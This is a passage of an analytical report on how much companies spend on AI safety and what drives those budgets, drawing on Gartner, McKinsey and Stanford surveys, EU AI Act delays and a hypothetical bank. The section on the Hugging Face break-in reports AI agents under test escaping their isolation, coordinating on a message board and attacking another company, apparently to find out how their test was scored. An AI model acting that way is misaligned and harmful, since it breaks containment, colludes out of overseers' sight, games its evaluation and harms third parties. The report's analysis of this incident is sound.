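The $51 billion for AI cybersecurity is the figure most likely to mislead. About $48.5 billion of it, or 94.5 percent, is what Gartner calls AI-amplified security, meaning security products that contain AI. For example, an email filter that uses AI to catch fraudulent messages protects the bank against criminals, but it does nothing to stop the bank's own agents from refunding the wrong customer. Quoting the $51 billion as spending on AI safety overstates even the market for securing AI by a factor of 18.

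This category will also grow as vendors add AI to products that companies already buy. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $247.5B security forecast makes post-quantum firewall refreshes the only upgrade* (2026) compares two Gartner forecasts. On those figures, AI-amplified products grow from 20 percent of information security spending in 2026 to 55 percent in 2030, while spending on everything else falls from roughly $200 billion to $168 billion. The percentages are only illustrative, according to the blog, because Gartner built the two forecasts separately. If they are roughly right, much of the growth in "AI cybersecurity" will come from companies replacing old products with newer versions that include AI.

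Gartner's categories overlap as well. It counts spending on securing AI under "AI cybersecurity" in its AI spending forecast and under "other security software" in its information security forecast. Adding the two forecasts together would count the same $2.8 billion twice.

### What 500 organisations expect to spend

A survey can capture salaries and lawyers' fees, which a software forecast leaves out. The most detailed recent one is the consulting firm McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), which surveyed about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents were responsible for, or experts in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment decisions.

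The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics from Stanford HAI, gives spending figures from a survey that the Stanford University institute ran with McKinsey. McKinsey labels the results 2026 and Stanford labels them 2025, but both use the same answers, so the matching average score in the two publications is not independent confirmation. The survey has no responses from China.

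The survey asked about investment in "responsible AI", which included hiring specialists, building or buying technical systems, and paying for legal services. This is broader than safety spending, because the legal services might concern copyright, for example.

| Company's yearly revenue | Under $5 million | $5 million to $25 million | $25 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 80% | 18% | 2% |
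| $1 billion to $10 billion | 59% | 32% | 9% |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | 44% | 43% | 13% |
| $30 billion or more | 18% | 41% | 41% |

Larger companies expect to spend more, but not necessarily a larger share of their revenue. For example, a company with revenue of $500 million that spends $2 million on responsible AI spends 0.4 percent of its revenue. One with revenue of $60 billion that spends $50 million, enough to put it in the survey's highest band, spends 0.08 percent. The lower share may be reasonable, since writing a policy doesn't take proportionally more work at a larger company, but the larger company may also have far more AI systems to test.

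These answers are hard to reconcile with Gartner's forecasts unless most of the money goes on things other than software. Several hundred companies have revenue of at least $30 billion. If 100 of them answered in the same proportions and each spent only the minimum of its band, they would spend about $1.9 billion in total. Stanford's chart, which has finer bands than the table above, gives the following minimums: $50 million for 22 companies, $25 million for 19, $10 million for 18, $5 million for 23 and $1 million for 15. The total is two-thirds of what Gartner expects the entire world to spend on securing AI, and nearly seven times its figure for governance platforms.

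Salaries and legal fees could explain much of the gap. The sample could too, because a company with a large responsible AI programme has more people who qualify to answer and more reason to take part. The figures are also for expected spending, and the published wording leaves unclear whether they cover one year or several. A manager who expects to spend $30 million by 2028 might have chosen the same band as one who expects to spend that much every year. The survey is decent evidence that large companies spend millions of dollars on responsible AI, but it can't support a worldwide total.

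In the survey, 48 percent of respondents named a lack of resources or budget as a barrier to responsible AI, up from 45 percent a year earlier, and 59 percent named gaps in knowledge and training. People who run a programme usually want more money, so the 48 percent is unsurprising, and it doesn't show how much more they need. The two barriers also overlap, since a bigger budget could pay for training.

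Respondents gave little attention to some of the risks they recognised. For example, 44 percent considered unintended actions by an AI system relevant to their organisation, but only 29 percent were actively working to reduce that risk. For inaccurate answers, the figures were much closer, at 74 and 71 percent. Agents that can act on wrong answers are newer than chatbots that give them, so companies may not have caught up. The survey also doesn't define how much work counts as "active", so it could mean anything from employing ten reviewers to adding a paragraph to a policy.

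### Does more spending buy better safety?

McKinsey scores the maturity of each organisation's responsible AI work from 1, for having developed basic practices, to 4, for running a comprehensive programme. The average rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year. The scores are based on what people say about their own organisations, and McKinsey added questions about controlling AI agents to the latest survey, so the two averages aren't fully comparable. Only about a third of organisations reached level 3 in strategy, governance or the control of agents.

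Organisations that invest at least $25 million in responsible AI have much higher maturity scores, and more of them say that AI contributes over 5 percent of their operating profit. McKinsey concludes that spending on responsible AI helps companies create value. But company size could explain these differences, as it could with Gartner's 25 percent prediction. Companies with revenue of $30 billion or more are about 20 times as likely to spend $25 million as those with revenue under $1 billion, and McKinsey's published summary doesn't compare companies of similar size. McKinsey also sells advice on AI, so it has some commercial interest in this conclusion.

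Gartner reported a similar finding for governance platforms. In a 2025 survey of 360 organisations, those that had deployed one were 3.4 times as likely to achieve high effectiveness in AI governance. The announcement doesn't include the underlying rates, which could be 5 percent without a platform and 17 percent with one, or 25 and 85 percent. The case for buying a platform is much weaker if 83 percent of buyers still fall short. Organisations that already govern AI well may also be more likely to buy one.

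AI incidents would be a better measure than maturity, but too few organisations in the survey reported any. The share that did was 8 percent in each year. Among them, the share that rated their own response "excellent" fell from 28 to 18 percent, which McKinsey presents as declining confidence. But 8 percent of 500 is only about 40 organisations, so about seven gave that rating in the latest survey, and four more would have kept the share at about 28 percent.

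Responsible AI policies are easier to count than safety spending, and the share of organisations without one fell from 24 to 11 percent in a year. However, Gartner found separately that 34 percent of organisations have well-defined AI governance policies but only partly follow them, which is a reason not to treat the spread of policies as progress in safety. A lawyer might write a policy in two weeks, but following it can mean testing every new system, which costs money every year.

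### How many people work on it?

Staff numbers would fill much of the gap between software sales and the real cost of safety, but the growth figure being cited is wrong. Stanford HAI's web summary, *Responsible AI* (2026), states that AI-specific governance roles grew 17 percent in 2025. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance workers, repeats this as evidence that the profession is maturing fast. But the chart in Stanford's full report shows that the share of organisations giving such roles primary responsibility for AI governance rose from 14 to 17 percent. That share counts an organisation with one AI governance manager the same as an organisation with 200, so it can't show how many people were hired.

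The same chart does help to explain why safety spending is hard to find. The information security department has primary responsibility for AI governance in 21 percent of organisations, and the risk or compliance department has it in another 19 percent. Staff in these departments also handle stolen passwords and money laundering rules, so unless they record their hours by subject, nobody can say what share of their salaries went on AI.

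In 2024 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted 524 firms that supplied AI assurance in the country. It estimated that they employed about 12,600 people and that the market was worth about £1 billion ($1.3 billion). Only 84 of the firms specialised in AI assurance, so the total depends heavily on how much of the other 440 firms' business the researchers included. The British figure is nearly half of what Gartner expects the world to spend on securing AI in 2026. But it includes services such as audits and advice, which Gartner's software categories mostly leave out, so the comparison almost certainly overstates Britain's share of global AI safety spending.

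### What AI developers disclose

Laboratories that train AI models probably do some of the most expensive safety work, but outsiders know little about what it costs. American accounting rules require a listed company to report total research and development costs, but not to list safety spending separately. These rules apply to Anthropic, which filed to go public in 2026. A laboratory that publishes a figure for safety spending chooses what to include in it.

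The best-known commitment was in computing power instead of dollars. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team for controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received it, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month. OpenAI hadn't published the total, so outsiders couldn't check whether it was keeping its promise.

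Even an AI company that published its accounts would struggle to give a single figure for safety spending. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something harmful and easier to sell. If that training costs $10 million, the company could honestly report anything from nothing to $10 million as safety spending. Spending to protect a model from theft is also hard to classify, because the model is the company's most valuable property.

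Published test results are easier to find than costs, but they are also incomplete. Stanford compared the standard tests, or benchmarks, that developers reported for seven leading models, mostly from late 2025. Nearly all the developers published results on tests of ability, such as mathematics and programming. Most results for safety and fairness tests were missing, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of them. Stanford points out that laboratories also run their own tests and rarely publish them in a form that others can compare, so a laboratory with no published safety results may still have spent money on safety testing. Nor would a full set of results show that a laboratory spent much, since running an existing benchmark is cheap.

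### One bank, three totals

Many companies have the same problem on a smaller scale, because they don't label much of their safety work as safety. A programmer who spends a week testing an agent before launch usually charges the time to the product. A risk manager may track AI systems with software the company already owns (Gartner says large companies had an average of eight tools for governance, risk and compliance in 2025). If a failed test delays a launch by two months, the company also loses the savings it expected from those months, but no invoice records the loss.

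Suppose the hypothetical bank spends its $600,000 hiring the four employees who review refunds. That year it also has other costs that someone could call AI safety. The table shows which of these would count toward Gartner's AI cybersecurity market, which a manager would probably include when answering McKinsey's survey, and which are safety spending, meaning evaluation, assurance and controls on AI risk.

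| Cost | AI cybersecurity | Responsible AI survey | Safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four reviewers | – | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Gateway that blocks suspicious requests to the agents | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Programmers' tests, charged to the product | – | – | $200,000 |
| Legal advice on AI and copyright | – | $100,000 | – |
| Email filter that uses AI | $250,000 | – | – |
| Total | $400,000 | $850,000 | $950,000 |

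All three totals are correct for what they measure. The manager leaves out the programmers' tests because they aren't in her budget and she may not know what they cost. If the bank reported only what it spent on securing AI, the figure would be $150,000.

The totals can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the next year the bank dismisses two of the reviewers, saving $300,000, and spends $350,000 to replace an old fraud detection system with one that uses AI. Its spending on AI cybersecurity rises by 88 percent, to $750,000, while its safety spending falls to $650,000 and half as many people check the agents' refunds.

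## What moves safety budgets?

A company that raises its safety spending can usually give several reasons, most of them partly true. Its managers may have read that rivals are buying, a legal deadline may be close, another company's AI may have failed badly, or investors may have left them room to spend. The evidence on which reason matters most is indirect, and comes from research on fashionable business software, surveys in which companies report which rules influence them, and studies of how listed companies treat their research budgets. None of it tracks AI safety budgets before and after a new hype-cycle chart, law or accident.

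### Four explanations and one crowded summer

The explanations differ in which companies should change their spending most and in what those companies should buy.

| If this drives spending | Companies that should change most | What they should buy |
|---|---|---|
| Industry analysts | Those whose managers read the charts, in any country | Products in categories that analysts rank |
| Law | Those whose AI systems the law covers, shortly before its deadline | Documents, audits and tests that the law requires |
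| Incidents | Those running similar systems, in the following months | Protection against the same kind of failure |
| Investors | Listed companies close to missing an earnings target | Less of anything they can postpone |

Timing alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart in 2026. Gartner published its first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms in June and its first Hype Cycle for AI Governance on 21 July. Three days later, the European Union published a law postponing some of its strictest AI rules. Also in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. If a European bank raised its safety budget in October, any of these events could have been the reason.

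Some of these events also push budgets in opposite directions. The postponement is a reason to spend later and the break-in is a reason to spend now, so a budget could stay the same even if both had large effects. It is more useful to compare companies that were exposed to one event but not the others. For example, Japanese retailers with no European customers can read Gartner's chart but are unaffected by the European postponement. If these retailers and European banks increased their purchases of governance platforms by similar proportions after the chart appeared, European law would be an unlikely cause.

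### The rewards of following fashion

The most relevant research on analysts' influence covers fashionable technologies in general and predates modern AI. Wang (2010), in *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, studied 109 large American companies, using Fortune 500 lists from 1994 to 2003. All appeared in Fortune's rankings of admired companies and reported their planned spending on eight technologies that had been fashionable at some point, including e-commerce, data warehouses and customer relationship software.

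Wang used press coverage to decide when a technology was in fashion. For each company, he counted how often its name appeared in articles that also mentioned a technology whose popularity was rising. He then looked at the company's reputation, its chief executive's pay and its financial performance in later years.

| Later result | Company named in the press alongside the technology | Company invested in the technology |
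|---|---|---|
| Reputation, next year | Higher | Higher |
| Chief executive's pay, next year | Higher | Higher |
| Financial performance, next year | No difference | Lower |
| Financial performance, by the third year | No difference | Higher |

Each $1 million a company invested in a fashionable technology was associated with about $45,000 more in salary and bonus for its chief executive the following year, regardless of how the company performed. Being mentioned alongside the technology improved companies' reputations even if they hadn't bought it. This benefit disappeared once press coverage of the technology had peaked.

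The directions of these effects are more believable than their sizes. Wang reports that each $1 million invested was associated with a rise of 0.66 points in a reputation score that runs from 1 to 10. At that rate, about $14 million would raise a company's score from 1 to 10, which can't be right for companies of this size.

The study also can't rule out other causes. An ambitious chief executive might give more interviews, buy more new software and negotiate better pay, without any of these causing the others. However, *What Bandwagons Bring* (Staw and Epstein, 2000), an earlier study of management methods, found a similar pattern. Companies associated with popular techniques, such as total quality management, were more admired and paid their chief executives more, but didn't perform better financially.

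Both studies examine what happens after a company follows a fashion. Their findings give managers a motive to buy what everyone is talking about, but they don't show that the talk caused the purchase. In an earlier paper, Wang argued that a concept's popularity in discussions of information technology increases adoption. But popularity in the press is broader than a position on Gartner's chart, and journalists and analysts may be responding to the same products.

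If the results carry over to AI safety, they favour spending that outsiders can see. At Wang's rate, a bank that spent $600,000 on a fashionable governance dashboard would pay its chief executive about $27,000 more the next year. Hiring four people to review refunds would probably attract no press coverage. The later improvement in performance is less likely to carry over. Most of the technologies in Wang's study eventually became part of how companies worked, but the main benefit of a good safety test is an accident that doesn't happen, which may never show up in a company's returns.

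### Shortlists and innovation budgets

There is better evidence that analysts influence which product a company buys. Gyurko (2009) reported that buyers commonly shortlist only vendors on the Magic Quadrant. Richard Stiennon's *Up and to the Right* (2012), a guide for vendors, says that buyers will almost certainly consider a vendor placed among the leaders. Stiennon was advising companies on how to climb the rankings, so he had a reason to make them sound important. Both accounts are more than a decade old.

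An analyst's shortlist mostly affects which vendor gets the money. A bank that has already decided to spend $300,000 on a governance platform might choose IBM over a smaller vendor because of the Magic Quadrant, but its safety budget would be the same either way. The ranking changes the budget only if the bank wouldn't otherwise have bought a platform, or if the bank takes the money from something else, such as testing.

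The best evidence that a chart affects the size of a budget is a remark in the fieldwork on industry analysts. One informant said in a webinar that he had worked with big American banks that spent their innovation budgets partly according to the Hype Cycle charts for their industry or for a particular technology. This is a secondhand account, and it concerns innovation budgets, which banks set aside for trying new things. A bank could use the chart to choose its experiments and still decide its safety budget in some other way.

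An analyst in the same fieldwork described clients who bought a technology early because Gartner expected it to advance, then couldn't deploy it when progress stalled and blamed the chart. This is decent evidence that some companies act on where the chart places a technology, although a manager whose project has failed also has a reason to blame someone outside the company.

Gartner's own research, however, suggests that banks expand their use of technology mainly for internal reasons. In *Top Tech Expansion Strategies in Banking and Investment Services for Product Leaders*, Regan and Nair (2024) report that 63 percent of buyers at banks and investment firms gave internal factors as key drivers of expansion. These included the organisation's growth (19 percent), analysis of usage (13 percent) and expanding needs (12 percent). If each buyer named one main driver, at most 37 percent named analysts,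 vendors, regulators, accidents or investors.

These buyers were adding to technology they already had, so the result may not apply to a bank buying its first governance platform. A manager might also report "expanding needs" without remembering that an analyst had suggested them. Still, the result supports a fifth explanation, that companies spend more on safety because they use more AI. Whatever Gartner publishes, the bank needs roughly twice as many people to review the same share of refunds if its agents handle twice as many disputes.

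The effect of analysts on safety budgets is easy to overestimate, because technologies near the peak of a hype cycle chart are often ones that companies have begun to deploy. Deployment would raise safety spending even if nobody read the chart. A fair test would compare companies that deploy similar numbers of AI agents but differ in how much analyst research they read.

Who is responsible for safety may also matter. McKinsey found that organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI, particularly a specialist governance role or an internal audit and ethics team, had an average maturity score of 2.6, compared with 1.8 where nobody was clearly accountable. Someone whose job is AI governance will probably ask for money each year, but an organisation that already intends to spend is also more likely to appoint someone to manage the money.

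### Which rules do companies cite?

There is at least survey evidence about AI for the legal explanation. Stanford HAI and McKinsey surveyed organisations on which rules and standards influenced their decisions about responsible AI.

| Rule or standard | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law | 65% | 60% |
| EU AI Act | 41% | 43% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not an option | 36% |
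| AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency | Not an option | 33% |
| US presidential executive order on AI | 19% | 21% |
| OECD AI Principles | 21% | 16% |
| None, or no change | 17% | 12% |

The rule organisations cited most often is a privacy law the EU adopted before ChatGPT existed. The ISO standard and the NIST framework are generally voluntary, so citing them doesn't show that a company acted under legal pressure. The share citing no influence may have fallen partly because of the questionnaire, since the 2024 version didn't offer NIST's framework as an answer for those who followed only that.

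"Influence" is also a loose word. A company could report the same influence after copying a few definitions into a policy or after hiring 20 testers. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in early 2025, but about a fifth of organisations still cited a presidential order in the survey that followed. Some may have meant one of Trump's own orders, and others may have kept a policy they wrote under Biden's.

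McKinsey's figures only weakly support its suggestion that companies are moving from compliance toward a search for business value. The perceived influence of the privacy law and the OECD's principles declined, as McKinsey notes, but that of the AI Act rose slightly. A company might also cite the privacy law less because it finished complying with it years ago and now worries about AI rules instead.

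The risks that organisations were working to reduce give a better reason to doubt the legal explanation. The share working to reduce inaccurate answers rose from 55 to 71 percent in a year, while the share working on regulatory compliance rose only from 50 to 53 percent. If legal deadlines had driven most of the new effort, compliance work should have grown faster. Some accuracy work may also be legally motivated, since laws can require accurate systems, but companies have commercial reasons to want correct answers as well.

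The regional results give little sign that the EU's AI Act has had a large effect, though they don't rule out some effect. The Act is one of the strictest AI laws, but European organisations had an average maturity score of 2.3, behind the 2.5 in Asia-Pacific (excluding China). Both regions improved by 0.3 in a year, while Latin America, which started lowest, improved by 0.4 and North America by only 0.1. The comparison is rough because organisations scored themselves, and an Indian company that sells software in Europe may have to follow European law.

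Uncertainty about regulation can also delay spending. In the survey, 41 percent of respondents named it as an obstacle to responsible AI. A company that expects the rules to change may postpone an audit to avoid paying for one that doesn't fit the new rules.

### Europe moves its deadline

The EU has since provided a better test by changing the timetable of the AI Act. The Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, examples include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan.

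The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, and they took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association. For high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

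Other duties are still on the old timetable. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general application date did not move. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, notes that from August companies still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the change as a general pause.

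The effect on a European bank therefore depends on the system. Software that scores loan applications has 16 more months before the high-risk rules apply. Agents that handle disputed card payments don't resemble any of the Commission's examples, so the postponement probably gives the bank no reason to test them less. If the bank does so anyway, its managers may be responding to a general impression that regulation has eased.

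The new dates could also affect when companies launch AI. Modulos, which sells AI governance software, explains that high-risk systems on the market before the new dates are exempt from the obligations until their design changes significantly. (Those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) A bank could launch a loan-scoring system in November 2027 and avoid the obligations for as long as it made no significant design changes. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then put off major improvements, including ones that would make the system safer.

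Clancy reports that European banks welcomed the delay, but that doesn't show what they did with their budgets. The largest figure in circulation is a Commission estimate, reported by the trade publication Capacity, that its proposals could save businesses up to €5 billion ($5.8 billion) in administrative costs by 2029. The estimate covers a wider package of digital rules, not just the AI delay, and the Commission made it before the changes became law. Saving money on paperwork also wouldn't necessarily mean spending less on testing.

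Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels has only given itself more time. Companies that agree would probably postpone their compliance spending and resume it as December 2027 approaches, though they may not resume it at all if they expect another delay.

Comparing banks would help to measure the effect. Suppose researchers collected average yearly spending on testing loan-scoring software at European banks and at similar banks elsewhere:

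| | Before the proposal | Afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| European banks | $1.0 million | $0.8 million | −$0.2 million |
| Similar banks outside Europe | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | +$0.1 million |

If European spending would otherwise have risen as much as it did elsewhere, the delay reduced it by $0.3 million per bank. The comparison has to start before November 2025, because banks could have slowed down as soon as the Commission proposed the delay. Starting in July 2026 might miss most of the effect.

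In August, after the delay had become law, Gartner still expected spending on AI governance platforms to grow quickly in 2027. That might mean demand doesn't depend on the deadline, or it might reflect companies hurrying that year to meet the new one.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

The July break-in is a good test of how incidents affect safety budgets, because it was serious and companies could hardly have planned for it. OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking abilities when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI thought it had isolated the agents, but METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them had been communicating on a message board and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was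 scored.

If incidents drive safety spending, companies that run agents like those involved should have increased theirs more than companies that use AI only to summarise documents. They should also have spent the money on specific measures, such as tighter limits on which networks an agent can reach, or monitoring of messages between agents. A company that responded by buying software to inventory its AI systems may have wanted something to show its board.

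Budgets may not show the break-in's effect yet. Companies whose financial year matches the calendar year set their 2026 budgets months before the break-in, and most of their accounts for the year will appear in 2027. Gartner's forecast of 2026 spending on securing AI was the same in August as in February. This is only weak evidence against a sudden rush to buy protection, because Gartner's analysts may have prepared most of the August forecast before the break-in.

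In the Stanford and McKinsey survey, taken a few months before the break-in, 29 percent of organisations were actively working to prevent unintended actions by AI systems, and 40 percent were working on intellectual property infringement. If the first share rises much faster than the second in the next survey, incidents like the break-in will be a plausible reason. Wider use of agents would be another, so the comparison should include only organisations that were already using them.

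Earlier data suggest that companies don't need an accident of their own before they act. The share of companies reporting an AI incident didn't change in a year, but the share working to reduce inaccuracy rose by 16 percentage points. They may have learned from other people's accidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, recorded 362 in 2025, up from 233 a year earlier. Companies may also have noticed their own chatbots making mistakes.

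Comparing the spending of companies that report incidents with that of companies that don't would be misleading, because spending can itself increase the number of reported incidents. A bank with four people checking refunds will find errors that a bank with none will miss. Among organisations that reported any incidents, the share reporting three to five rose from 30 to 50 percent in a year. Their systems may have become less reliable, or their staff may have become better at noticing errors. Looking at how a bank's spending changes after an incident at another company avoids this problem, because the bank's own monitoring had no effect on, for example, whether agents broke into Hugging Face.

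Incidents can also affect budgets through the courts. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026, alleging inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A company that improves its controls after reading about the lawsuit is responding to legal risk as well as to the attack.

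### Earnings targets

Securities analysts forecast how much profit a listed company will make each quarter, and its share price can fall sharply if it misses the forecast. Managers can raise this quarter's profit by cutting spending whose benefits come later. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed about 400 financial executives and asked what they would do if they were about to miss an earnings target. About 80 percent said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance. More than half said they would delay a new project, even at some cost to the company's value.

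Safety testing looks easy to cut because it costs money now and prevents accidents that might not have happened anyway. But the executives were describing what they would do, and the survey didn't track their budgets. Bonuses can add to the pressure to cut. *Long-term Performance Incentives and IT Investments* (2015) cites a criticism from the 1970s that short-term bonuses may lead managers to cut research and equipment to increase their pay.

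For a company that buys AI, a safety budget may be too small to be worth cutting to meet an earnings target. Suppose the hypothetical bank has 300 million shares and is about to miss its target by one cent a share, or $3 million. Cancelling its $600,000 safety budget would cover only a fifth of the gap, before tax, so its managers would look for larger savings first. The more likely danger is that they order every department to cut 10 percent, and the head of AI governance has no accident to cite in defence of her budget.

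*The Dark Side of Analyst Coverage* (He and Tian, 2013) provides stronger evidence of a causal effect. He and Tian found that companies followed by more securities analysts produced fewer patents, and that other patents cited theirs less. Companies with many analysts could differ from others in other ways, so He and Tian also studied companies that lost analysts when brokerage firms closed or merged. Companies usually do nothing to cause such a loss. Those that lost analysts went on to produce more patents than similar companies that kept theirs, which suggests that pressure from analysts had been discouraging long-term research.

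Other studies of similar events have reached different conclusions. *The Real Effects of Financial Shocks* (Derrien and Kecskés, 2013) found that companies that lost an analyst cut their investment by 1.9 percent of total assets, compared with similar companies. Derrien and Kecskés argue that investors know less about a company with fewer analysts and therefore charge more to finance it. *Firms' Innovation Strategy under the Shadow of Analyst Coverage* (Guo, Pérez-Castrillo and Toldrà-Simats, 2019) found that more coverage led companies to cut their own research but to buy more innovative firms and invest more in start-ups. Overall, the companies' patents increased.

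These findings can be partly reconciled, because securities analysts may make slow internal research harder to defend while making it cheaper to raise money for projects that investors can understand. A company under this pressure might close its own testing team and buy a start-up that sells testing tools. Its accounts would show an investment in AI safety, although fewer people might be testing its own systems.

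Patents are a poor measure of safety work because most of it doesn't produce any. The research is more relevant to the companies that develop AI models, because they do long-term safety research that may cost enough to affect their financial results. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026, so the company has no history of quarterly targets to study.

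*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) is probably the closest guide to what listing on the stock market might do to AI developers. It compares companies that went public with companies that planned to but withdrew, often because the stock market had fallen. After listing, the quality of companies' own inventions declined and skilled inventors left, although they also hired new people and bought inventions from others. If AI developers follow this pattern, the first sign of trouble could be safety researchers leaving, even while the safety budget grows.

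But AI developers differ from the companies in these studies. Their investors may care more about revenue growth and new models than about this quarter's profit. In that case, the pressure would mostly affect time and computing power. Without cutting its safety staff or budget, a laboratory could give the staff two weeks to test a model instead of six, or move computing power from safety research to paying customers.

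### When a forecast cites the law

The explanations are hard to separate, partly because analysts use some of the others, such as regulation, to support their forecasts. In February, Gartner backed its forecast for AI governance by predicting that AI regulation would quadruple by 2030, spread to 75 percent of the world's economies and lead to $1 billion in compliance spending. It also estimated that effective governance technology could reduce companies' regulatory costs by 20 percent.

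A bank that buys a governance platform after reading this forecast has responded to both Gartner and the law. The forecast's main argument depends on the law. The bank's lawyers would have told it about the law anyway, but without the forecast they might have recommended an audit or hiring two more people instead. Vendors also use both in their marketing. Modulos, for example, advertises its place in Gartner's first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms on the same page as its guide to the new European dates.

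Researchers could use the European delay to separate the effect of the deadline from that of Gartner's research by comparing European banks that subscribe to Gartner with similar banks that don't. If only the deadline matters, both groups should postpone about the same amount of spending. If subscribers keep buying platforms while the others wait, Gartner's research probably has its own effect. Subscribers tend to be larger and to buy more technology anyway, so the comparison would have to account for each bank's size and how much AI it uses.

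On present evidence, law is the most plausible of the four explanations for why companies start safety programmes, since many cite the AI Act and few say that rules or standards had no influence. The support is weaker than the survey suggests, because a manager who wants money for testing has good reason to say that the law requires it. A finance director would find that harder to refuse than a general worry about agents. The manager may give the same answer in a survey, even if she first became concerned after reading about Hugging Face.

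Analysts probably influence which products companies buy more than how much they spend in total. The research on investors has the best methods, but it is the furthest from AI safety, and researchers disagree about whether securities analysts help or harm long-term work. The effect of incidents is the least certain, though the break-in should make it easier to measure once companies report their spending for 2026 and 2027. Growth in companies' own use of AI could account for more of the increase than any of the four explanations, and a study that left it out would probably attribute its effect to whichever explanation was being tested.

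## Do customers' demands pay for real testing?

Customers can push a company that sells AI to spend money on safety, even where no law does, because the company can lose a sale if it has no proof that its product is safe. These demands help pay for certificates and the auditors who issue them. There is much less evidence that they pay for tests of how AI systems behave. Buyers often rely on documents, and a vendor can produce good documents with little testing.

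### One sale, from questionnaire to launch

Suppose a small software vendor sells the hypothetical bank the agents that handle disputed payments, and builds those agents on a model it rents from an AI lab.

| Step | Who pays | What they look at |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The vendor, for writing answers, and the bank, for reading them | The vendor's description of its product |
| Certificate or audit report | The vendor | The vendor's procedures and controls |
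| Contract | Both sides, for lawyers | Who bears which losses, and what the bank may inspect later |
| Trial | Usually the bank | The agents' decisions on old disputes |
| Checks after launch | The bank | The agents' decisions about real customers |

The first three steps can all go well without anyone at the bank seeing the agents decide a single dispute.

Buyers' security questionnaires now cover the guardrails that vendors put on AI products, according to BDO's *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust*. The best evidence on how vendors answer comes from American local government, where more than 300 public bodies use the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people at vendors and public agencies.

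Of the 39 forms, 21 contained no performance results. Most of those 21 mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no number. Other vendors gave a score, such as 90 percent accuracy "based on internal testing", without describing the test, so a buyer can't tell whether the questions were hard. Vendors were much better at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got top marks on that.

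Some of this vagueness arises because the form is public. Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that competitors could use public-records laws to learn their methods, and many treated the form as an advertisement. A bank that promises confidentiality might get fuller answers. But some vendors couldn't answer because they had built on another company's model and didn't know what data had gone into it. The bank's small vendor would have the same problem, even if the bank insisted on an answer.

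The contract can make up for some of what the bank doesn't know. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a ban on training models with the customer's data, a right to audit, warranties about where the training data came from, and logs detailed enough for the customer to meet its own legal duties. It also advises buyers to update their file on a vendor whenever the model version changes. The recommended terms mostly concern data and legal risk. A bank worried about wrongful refunds would also want a maximum error rate above which it could stop paying.

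Demanding terms can discourage vendors, though. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), which reports on surveys and interviews about selling to the US Department of Defense, found that the department's unusual terms and long specifications were costly and risky for AI firms. If a buyer that large puts vendors off, a medium-sized bank probably can't dictate terms to a leading laboratory.

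A trial would tell the bank more, if it is big enough. Suppose the agents get one dispute in 200 wrong, which would mean 500 mistakes a year at a bank with 100,000 disputes. The chance that a trial of *n* disputes contains at least one mistake is:

$$1 - 0.995^n$$

A test with 50 disputes has only a 22 percent chance of finding at least one mistake, so the agents would usually look perfect. The chance rises to 78 percent with 300 disputes and 99 percent with 1,000. The bank already has the old disputes, so its main cost is staff time to prepare them and check the answers.

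There is little public evidence on how many buyers run such trials. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend pilots and independent tests, but found that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret technical detail. Some companies check their AI after launch. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, a logistics firm, monitors its AI assistant with a set of measures and regularly interviews the staff who use it.

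### Why buyers rely on signals

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when buyers can't judge quality. His example was used cars, but the argument also applies to AI agents. Suppose a bank wants to buy an agent, and half of all vendors are careful. Careful vendors' agents are worth $500,000 to the bank and cost $420,000 to build and test. Careless vendors' agents are worth $300,000 and cost $250,000. If the bank can't tell them apart, it will pay at most the average value, $400,000. At that price a careful vendor loses $20,000 on every sale, so it stops testing or leaves the market. Once buyers realise this, they pay no more than $300,000.

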